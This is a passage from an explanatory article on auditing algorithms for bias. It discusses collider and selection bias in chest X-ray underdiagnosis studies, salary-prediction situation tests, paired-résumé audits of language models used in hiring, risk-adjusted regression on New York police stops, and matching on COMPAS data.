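*Nature Medicine* published two critical letters the following year. The first, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), argued that the design could not show whether the models were biased, because the groups' data might differ in the mix of patients (such as their ages), how common each disease is, and how accurately doctors labelled it.

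The first two, they argued, shift both error rates together when everyone has the same threshold. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. Developers can correct for such differences by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds. (Prevalence alone would not create a gap in a model that used only the signs of disease, as the invented hospital shows, but chest X-rays give these models plenty of other information.)

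Labelling errors are harder to fix. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, the same pattern in an image is labelled "disease" for some patients and "no finding" for others. The test data came from a random split of the same records, so they contain the same errors. An audit might then find no gap in a model that copied the doctors' bias, but find one in a model that correctly identified the overlooked patients. If auditors assume that the test labels are right, they must assume the same of the training labels, which means the model cannot have learned the bias from them. Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that software had extracted the labels from radiology reports. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the software's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels on which 1 is perfect, was as low as 0.76 against radiologists' labels. The researchers did not suggest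 that the models were fair.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued in the second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that auditors must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to group membership.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both letters in the same journal that year. Their original paper had already acknowledged some of these points, namely that the disparities probably originate in the data, that the labels may contain doctors' own underdiagnosis, and that nobody had checked the labelling software on different groups. On prevalence, they held that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when a disease is rarer in one group, because the patients the model misses still miss out on care. The letters dispute what can be inferred about the gap's cause and largely leave this argument about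 harm unanswered, although Bernhardt and colleagues reply that nobody knows what to fix without knowing the cause.

### Similar ranking, different error rates

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) asked whether models are worse at telling sick from healthy in some groups, or whether a single threshold works better for some groups than others. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine publicly available image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). They set one threshold per model to catch 80% of positive cases in validation data. The gaps below are between the race groups with the highest and lowest values.

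| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |

Groups with lower false positive rates also tended to have lower true positive rates. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model flagged 13% of Hispanic and 28% of White patients who did not have the finding. It detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic and 70% of White patients who had it.

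A model that infers prevalence from the image would produce this pattern. In the formula above, the odds in the group multiply every patient's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking within the group unchanged but moves people across a shared threshold. Other causes are possible, and Lotfinia and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, but they did rule out some simple ones. The gap in false positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when they held hospital, age band and X-ray view fixed. Pretraining an encoder on racially balanced data did not remove the gap, and an encoder with random weights had a gap of about the same size. In contrast, most of the gaps between insurance groups were no longer significant within age bands.

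The absence of a gap in AUC is less certain. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate gap. Some earlier audits may have mistaken chance differences for real gaps, because they treated several images of one patient as independent. When Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled race labels among patients, a test that treated images as independent found a "significant" gap in false positive rates 52% of the time.

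For each finding, auditors can use its prevalence in each group to predict how a model would score the groups if it used race as a clue. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that in CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients have an enlarged heart. A model that used race as a clue should score Black patients higher for this condition. If it scores them lower, something other than this difference in prevalence is responsible.

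To test the other possible cause, labelling errors, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. Where the image did not clearly reveal a patient's group, the errors did no significant damage, because the model learned the correct pattern from the other group. As patients' group became easier to identify, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group. Doctors' underdiagnosis could therefore pass into a chest X-ray model in the way Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues feared, but the experiment doesn't show how much underdiagnosis there is in the real labels.

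Radiologists disagreed at similar rates in most groups, which *From Detection to Mitigation* takes as a sign that label noise is not a major cause. But comparing disagreement rates would not reveal a bias that the radiologists share, since doctors who all overlook the same patients do not disagree about them.

### How the collider returns

The labels in this dispute fail the editing test. Software took the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the images, so an edited image could have changed the report and with it the label. If group membership also affects what doctors record, the graph is

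A → recorded diagnosis ← image → Ŷ

This is the graph of the loan screen, and holding the recorded diagnosis fixed opens the path.

Disease severity is one likely route. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have severe pneumonia and 50 have mild pneumonia. In both groups, a model flags 90% of severe cases, 50% of mild cases and 10% of healthy patients. Doctors record every case in group 0. In group 1 they record every severe case but only 20 of the 50 mild ones, and the model flags recorded and overlooked mild cases at the same rate.

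| Audit | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Against true disease | 70%, 70% | 10%, 10% |
| Against recorded diagnosis | 70%, 78.6% | 10%, 11.3% |

Among patients with a recorded diagnosis, those in group 1 are sicker on average, so the model detects a larger share of them. Some group 1 patients labeled healthy have mild pneumonia, which raises the group's false positive rate. The model appears to underdiagnose group 1 *less*, even though doctors miss disease in that group more often. This kind of bias would hide underdiagnosis by the model. It also shifts each error rate in the same direction as inferred prevalence does, so an auditor cannot use that pattern to distinguish the two.

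A second illness can make the disease itself a collider, even with perfect labels. Suppose heart failure affects 20% of each group, makes pneumonia more likely and changes the X-ray. Group 1 has more exposure to infection. The graph is

A → pneumonia ← heart failure → image → Ŷ

Suppose 20% of patients in each group have heart failure. In group 0, the chance of pneumonia is 30% with heart failure and 5% without it. In group 1, the chances are 50% and 25%. Then 60% of group 0's pneumonia patients have heart failure, compared with 33% of group 1's. If the model detects 90% of pneumonia cases with heart failure and 70% of the others in either group, its true positive rate is 82% in group 0 and 77% in group 1. The rates differ because pneumonia patients in group 1 are less likely to also have heart failure, which makes the X-ray look abnormal.

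Makar and D'Amour removed part of this problem from their experiment on CheXpert. They left out patients without pneumonia who might have another lung condition, because some of those conditions look similar to pneumonia. The comparison group is therefore healthy, but patients with pneumonia may still have a second illness.

Severity can also cause a gap without a collider. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes patients who get ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease because referral policies vary by location. If location is the group, the path group → stage → image is already open, and comparing people with the same diagnosis does not close it. Jones and colleagues warn that the disease may then be harder to detect in some groups, so a performance gap is not by itself a meaningful measure of bias in the algorithm.

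### Selection into the dataset

Selection also involves a collider, but the people who assembled the data have already conditioned on it. If disease and group both affect who gets an X-ray, the path is

A → selection ← disease → image → Ŷ

This is Anthis and Veitch's case of selection on the label. Holding the disease fixed blocks the path that selection opened, so equalized odds is the right test.

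Suppose the invented hospital loses the records of a random half of group 1's patients without pneumonia. Pneumonia prevalence in group 1's data rises from 40% to 57%, and the shadow-only model now flags 36% of the group's patients instead of 27%. Its true positive rate stays at 60% and its false positive rate stays at 5%.

A model that trains on selected data may still learn to use the group. To show this, Makar and D'Amour sampled CheXpert so that women made up 90% of the patients with pneumonia and only 10% of the healthy ones. An ordinary network learned to treat being female as a sign of pneumonia. It did best on test data with the same imbalance, and its performance fell quickly as the imbalance changed. They then trained another network on weighted data, with weights of

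Pr(disease status) × Pr(sex) / Pr(disease status and sex together)

Weighting each healthy woman as 3.4 people and each man with pneumonia as 6.6 makes disease and sex unrelated. A penalty also discouraged the network from encoding sex. This network did worse on data like the training set and better on the data that differed most from it. Makar and D'Amour also proved that, in their graph, a model whose scores are independent of sex given the disease has the same average loss regardless of how the sexes are distributed among sick and healthy patients. An audit within the label can therefore help predict whether a model will work at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

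Comparing within the label helps only if selection works through the label. The race data in the 2021 study probably did not meet this condition. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images lack them. Admission depends on how ill a patient is, and it may depend on group too:

A → intensive care ← severity → image → Ŷ

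Holding the diagnosis fixed cannot close this path, because the diagnosis is not on it. If one group's patients had to be sicker to get a hospital bed, their X-rays would show disease more clearly than those of other patients with the same diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did not expect selection bias, because the datasets' descriptions mention no exclusion criteria.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

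Images, diagnoses and group membership alone are not enough to show which explanation is right, as Jones and colleagues also stress, so testing each explanation requires a further measurement.

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers prevalence from the image | Error rates after retraining on data weighted to make the disease equally common in every group | The gap shrinks |
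| Groups get scans at different stages of disease | Stage, from a source other than the X-ray report, for everyone with the disease | Stage differs by group, and the gap disappears among patients at the same stage |
| Doctors record mild cases less often in one group | A reference diagnosis, such as a CT scan read by someone who does not know the patient's group | The gap changes when the reference replaces the recorded diagnosis |
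| A second illness affects both the disease and the image | The second illness, in patients with and without the disease | The gap disappears among patients who match on both illnesses |
| Severity and group affect who is in the data | Severity and group for the people left out | Equally ill patients have different chances of inclusion |

More than one explanation may hold, so a gap can shrink at several of these steps. The reference diagnosis is probably the most useful single addition, because without it the auditor doesn't know which patients the model missed. It has to cover a random sample of patients, including those recorded as healthy. If doctors order CT scans only for patients they already suspect have the disease, severity and group may both affect who gets one, and the new labels will have the same problem as the old ones.

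## Salary predictions: comparing people on causes instead of outcomes

An auditor who doubts the recorded outcome, or suspects it is a collider, can instead compare people on the causes of that outcome. For salaries, that means comparing employees with the same education, hours and type of work. The auditor has to decide which variables to hold fixed, and a poor choice can hide discrimination.

*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a company whose model uses race, education and suburb to predict whether each of six highly educated employees earns more than $50,000.

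| | In suburb A | In suburb B | Predicted to earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White employees | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Black employees | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The model predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. An auditor who compares white and Black employees with the same education and suburb therefore finds no difference. An auditor who matches them on education alone finds that the model predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white employees and one third of the Black employees.

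### How pairing on suburb hides discrimination

Xu and colleagues regard suburb as irrelevant to what someone should earn. But salary affects which suburb people live in, because higher earners can afford more expensive areas. Race also affects suburb, for example through housing discrimination. The graph is race → suburb ← salary, with a further arrow from race to salary if the employer discriminates.

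To see the collider's effect, suppose that suburb A is the expensive one and that a company has 300 white and 300 Black employees, all equally qualified.

| | Suburb A, over $50,000 | Suburb A, under | Suburb B, over $50,000 | Suburb B, under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White employees | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Black employees | 80 | 20 | 40 | 160 |

Overall, 60% of white employees and 40% of Black employees earn over $50,000. Their qualifications are the same, so the 20-point difference is pay discrimination. The difference disappears within each suburb. In suburb A, 80% of both races earn over $50,000, and in suburb B, 20% of both do.

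At either salary level, Black employees are less likely than white employees to live in suburb A, so those who do live there are more likely to have needed a high salary to get in. If the company paid both races alike, so that half of each earned over $50,000, 86% of suburb A's Black residents would be high earners, compared with 73% of its white residents. Pay discrimination lowers the share of high earners among Black residents, and in this example it exactly cancels the collider's effect.

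For a model trained on these records, race doesn't improve predictions once the suburb is known. The model predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A, where two thirds of the white employees and one third of the Black employees live, as in the six-person example. The racial gap in its predictions is wider than the gap in actual pay.

An error-rate audit would flag this model. Its true positive rate is 89% for white employees and 67% for Black employees, and its false positive rates are 33% and 11%, respectively. Holding salary fixed leaves the path race → suburb → prediction open.

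### A theorem about what to hold fixed

Xu and colleagues define the direct effect of race as the change in a person's chance of a high salary if somebody could switch their race while setting every other variable to a chosen value. Nobody can run that experiment, but they prove that ordinary data can give the same answer:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, direct causes of Y as in x)

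Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention rather than selecting people who already have that value. X is every variable except A and Y. The direct effect is the right-hand side for one group minus the right-hand side for the other. The auditor has to hold fixed all the direct causes of the outcome except A, and none of the outcome's effects.

The proof has three steps. Setting an effect of the outcome cannot change the outcome, so variables like suburb drop out. Once the direct causes have fixed values, more distant causes make no difference, so they drop out too. With all the direct causes held fixed, no non-causal path into Y remains open, so observing people with those values gives the same result for Y as setting the values by experiment.

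The theorem assumes that the data contain every common cause of two variables, but two corollaries make it easier to use. First, an auditor may also hold indirect causes fixed, which helps when nobody is sure which causes are direct. Second, the theorem still holds when other variables in the graph are unobserved, as long as the auditor knows every direct cause and has data on each one.

That last condition is hard to meet because a cause of the outcome can also be a collider, as grades were in the example of the employer who ranks applicants partly on confidence. If race affects education, and unrecorded talent affects both education and salary, comparing equally educated people opens a path between race and salary through talent, which can mask lower pay for the same work. Collider bias can therefore occur even when the comparison leaves out the effects of the outcome.

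### The Unbiased Situation Test

In a situation test, researchers send pairs of people who have the same qualifications but differ in race, sex or age to apply for the same job. The simplest software version, which Xu and colleagues call the naive situation test, changes a person's race in the input and runs the model again. They propose replacing it with the Unbiased Situation Test, which is meant for an agency that can run a company's model but has neither the model's training data nor a representative sample of the population.

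1. Using a causal graph from the regulator, the auditor sorts the inputs other than race into causes of salary (B) and everything else (C), such as suburb.
2. The auditor takes one person's record and makes a copy with the race changed.
3. For each of the two races, the auditor keeps B as it is, runs the model with every value of C, and averages the outputs using weights from a source such as the census.
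4. The auditor subtracts one average from the other. If the difference reaches a threshold that the regulator has set, it counts as discrimination.

The printed formula for the average is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | a, b, c) × P(c), summed over the values c

The weights should be P(c | a, b), the share of people of the same race and education who live in each suburb, rather than P(c), the share of the whole population who live there. In the six-person example, P(c) is one half for each suburb, so both races get an average of 50% and the test clears the model it was meant to catch. It would clear any model whose predictions don't depend on race once the other inputs are fixed. Weighting by P(c | a, b) gives averages of two thirds for white employees and one third for Black employees, so the gap reappears. An auditor could make this correction with census figures broken down by race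 and education.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the test, because it concerns actual salaries and the test concerns predictions. Suburb is an effect of actual salary but a cause of the prediction, since the model takes it as an input. An auditor who applied the definition of a direct effect literally to the prediction would hold suburb fixed, which is the naive test. That test correctly shows that the model makes no direct use of race. Averaging over suburb needs a separate justification, that where people live is not a legitimate basis for their pay. Xu and colleagues leave that judgement to the regulator.

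The method therefore assumes that the regulator has identified every direct cause of salary, that the company's model uses all the legitimate ones, and that reliable population statistics exist for the rest. If a model does not take race as an input, Xu and colleagues treat the effects of race that act as proxies for it, called "redline" variables, as the protected attribute.

### Tests on simulated and census data

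On five simulated datasets of 50,000 records each, including the collider gave an average error of 0.143 to 0.154 in the direct effect. Leaving it out reduced the error to between 0.066 and 0.074. The theorem suggests the error should be close to zero with so many records, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the remaining error.

They then used 46,447 people from the Adult census data. The data don't record suburb, so they simulated it as an effect of race and salary. Adding it raised the accuracy of four kinds of model from about 81% to about 90%, which shows why a company would want such a variable. They estimated the effect of race on salary in the full dataset, holding the causes of salary fixed, to establish who had suffered discrimination. They then audited a random 1% of people with both tests. Recall is the share of true cases that a test flagged, and precision is the share of flagged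 cases that were true.

| Model | Recall, naive and unbiased test | Precision, naive and unbiased test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3%, 71.7% | 80.3%, 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1%, 89.1% | 64.6%, 81.0% |
| Random forest | 57.7%, 65.2% | 86.9%, 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9%, 69.2% | 82.8%, 97.2% |

Audit agencies often work from complaints, which are not a representative sample. Xu and colleagues simulated this by changing the proportion of true cases among the people audited. For the support vector machine, an audit that removed the collider and relied on the sample found only 36% to 40% of the true cases. The unbiased test found 89% to 90%, because it takes its weights from outside the sample.

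What these figures measure is less clear, because the true cases come from salaries in the data, while the tests examine the model's predictions. When Xu and colleagues later rank the models by fairness, they count the unfair treatment in a true case as *corrected* by the model if the test does not flag it. The random forest ranks best, with 35% corrected. But the test's recall of 65% for that model implies that it missed 35% of true cases, which is nearly the same figure. The same people cannot count both as cases the test missed and as cases the model corrected.

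The reported size of the simulated suburb also conflicts with the printed rules, which put only white people with high salaries in suburb B. Only 24% of the sample earn over $50,000, so at most 24% could live there, but the paper reports 37%. The rules may describe a tendency that the simulation followed with some randomness.

### Paired résumés

A paired test is more reliable when the auditor writes the records, because the auditor then knows exactly how they differ. The test also doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done well in the job, so it uses no outcome label that would need correcting or could act as a collider.

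*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

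Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is 2.1 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

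These results concern names alone. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, titles, pronouns and descriptions to 2,484 anonymous résumés. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions had descriptions such as "decisive", and the female versions had descriptions such as "empathetic". The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role.

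The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. When only the descriptions differed, male-coded wording got the higher estimate in all eight cases. An auditor who regards "empathetic" as a real difference between candidates would hold it fixed and find a smaller gap, or none, while one who regards it as a common way of describing women would let it vary.

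### Controlling for risk alone

Auditors of past decisions cannot write the records themselves, so they usually use regression to adjust for differences. *Mitigating Omitted- and Included-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2024) addresses two opposite dangers of this approach. Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves out something relevant to the decision. Included-variable bias arises when the auditor controls for something that is related to race but irrelevant to the purpose of the decision, such as suburb in the salary example.

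Their method, risk-adjusted regression, puts all the recorded variables to a single use. The auditor first estimates each person's risk, meaning the chance of the outcome that the decision is about. The auditor then compares decisions across groups among people with similar estimated risk, with no other controls:

Pr(decision = 1 | group, risk) = logit⁻¹(θ for the group + g(risk))

The function g describes how decisions depend on risk, and the difference between two groups' values of θ is the disparity in log-odds. Finally, the auditor calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

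An early version of their work applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they suspect of carrying a weapon, so the relevant risk is the chance that a frisk would find one.

| What the analyst controls for | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
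| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

Controlling for everything removed most of the disparity. The controls included whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which is related to race but a poor predictor of weapons. Controlling for risk made the disparity larger than with no controls, because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians).

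The risk estimates come from people whom officers frisked, so the estimates could be wrong if officers relied on something they did not record. Jung and colleagues found that the disparity would remain even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

This method compares people by their risk, whereas an error-rate audit compares them by what the frisk eventually found. But risk can also be a collider, because several features determine it. Jung and colleagues measure whether a practice burdens one group more than that group's risk justifies, which can happen even if the decision maker ignores race. They do not claim to estimate the effect of race on decisions.

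### Matching on COMPAS data

Beigang still compares error rates, but uses matching to compare only people with similar relevant traits. This is meant to resolve the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity, which an imperfect predictor generally cannot satisfy together when base rates differ. If the matched groups also have equal base rates, equal error rates imply that the same share of each group is predicted positive and that the same proportion of those predictions is correct.

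Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tried this on the COMPAS data in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. They divided defendants into 18 categories by sex, age (three bands), and number of prior offences (none, one, or more than one). They then equalized the numbers of Black and white defendants in each category, either by adding randomly chosen records to the smaller group or by deleting records from the larger one. The gaps below are in percentage points. The last column is the gap in the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended.

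| Charge and matching | Records | False positive gap | False negative gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, unmatched | 1,366 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery, records added | 1,680 | 11.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Battery, records deleted | 1,052 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Theft, unmatched | 1,105 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft, records added | 1,458 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Matching reduced the error-rate gaps by about a third to two fifths, but Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every dataset. Honenberger and colleagues conclude that the original analysis may have overstated the gaps, but that the gaps that remain after matching strengthen the case that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of equalized odds.

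The remaining gaps may have other explanations. A defendant with two prior offences and one with twenty fall in the same category, so the matched groups may still differ in their records. The groups could also differ in an unrecorded cause of reoffending. Such a cause would make reoffending a collider, and the matched comparison still holds reoffending fixed.

The claim that matching reconciles the two criteria also has only partial support. Honenberger and colleagues measure the conflict by adding the two error-rate gaps and subtracting the predictive parity gap. For theft, this figure fell from 26.1 to 13.1 points, but only because the error-rate gaps shrank. The predictive parity gap grew slightly.

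In another dataset, they paired defendants with exactly the same age, number of priors and charge, and the false positive gap fell to 8.4 points. They advise against using this dataset, in which half of the defendants had no prior offences, compared with 29% in the original, and some records appeared up to seven times. Reweighting, as in controlled evaluation, would avoid discarding people, but it also depends on finding similar people in both groups.

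### The loan screen under each comparison

At the invented bank, which approves steady earners and nobody else, these methods give different answers.

| Comparison | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among steady earners | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate among applicants without steady income | 0% | 0% |
| Approval rate among applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, given income and wealth | 25% | 75% |
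| True positive rate after matching on income | 66.7% | 75% |
| True positive rate after matching on income and wealth, with half of each group wealthy | 70% | 70% |

The gap disappears among people with equal features. Comparing these people is the right way to find out whether the bank treats applicants differently because of their group, and it doesn't require knowing who repaid.

An auditor with data on wealth would find a gap of 50 points between the groups at equal risk, because most of group 0's applicants at this level of risk have family wealth but no steady income. Risk is a collider here, as qualification was under the revised version of equalized odds, so the gap is not evidence that the bank uses group membership. With only the bank's own data, the auditor would find no gap at equal risk either.

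Matching on income does not change the error-rate gap, because income already has the same distribution in both groups. The gap closes only when the auditor also matches on wealth.

### When features carry past discrimination

Comparing people with equal features treats those features as a fair starting point. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, question this with the example of Clara, whom a university denies tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also denied tenure, so a comparison with him suggests that the university treated her fairly. But Clara is a mother, and research has found that women in academia lose more research time to parenthood than men do. If Clara published six fewer papers because of motherhood, the better comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and did get tenure.

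Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, which means he differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, who also differs in whatever the protected attribute has affected. To construct a comparator like Vincent, an auditor uses a causal model to infer what is particular to Clara from her record, changes her gender in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on gender. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) develops a similar audit.

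The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann goes further, arguing that race affects so much of a person's life that comparing people who differ only in skin colour misses what race is. She is also suspicious of any attempt to measure the causal effect of race. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept the criticism of the standard comparator but think that causal models can provide a better one. Deciding who counts as similar to Clara is a normative judgement that no distance formula can avoid, and they do not claim that Vincent is the correct choice.

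Auditors can still control for features, but they have to justify each one separately, as the law already requires in some cases. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful under EU law if it serves a legitimate goal by proportionate means, and courts decide this case by case.

The right comparison for Clara depends on why the university counts publications. If it wants to predict her future research, 12 papers written while doing most of the childcare may be as good a sign as 18 written without that work. If tenure is a reward for past work, Mike is the more natural comparison.

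The bank has a reason to consider income even when discrimination has affected it. Suppose employers discriminate, so that 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have steady income. Approval rates then differ by 10 points, although the bank treats equal earners alike. The difference in income is unjust, but a low income still makes a loan harder to repay, and a borrower who defaults can end up worse off. A company that sets salaries has no comparable reason to consider suburb.

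Prior convictions are harder to judge, because they may measure conduct differently in each group. Honenberger and colleagues warn that if racial profiling has added to Black defendants' records, matching on prior offences will understate the unfairness. An auditor could match only on convictions for violent crime, where differences in policing seem to matter less, and report how much the gap changes.
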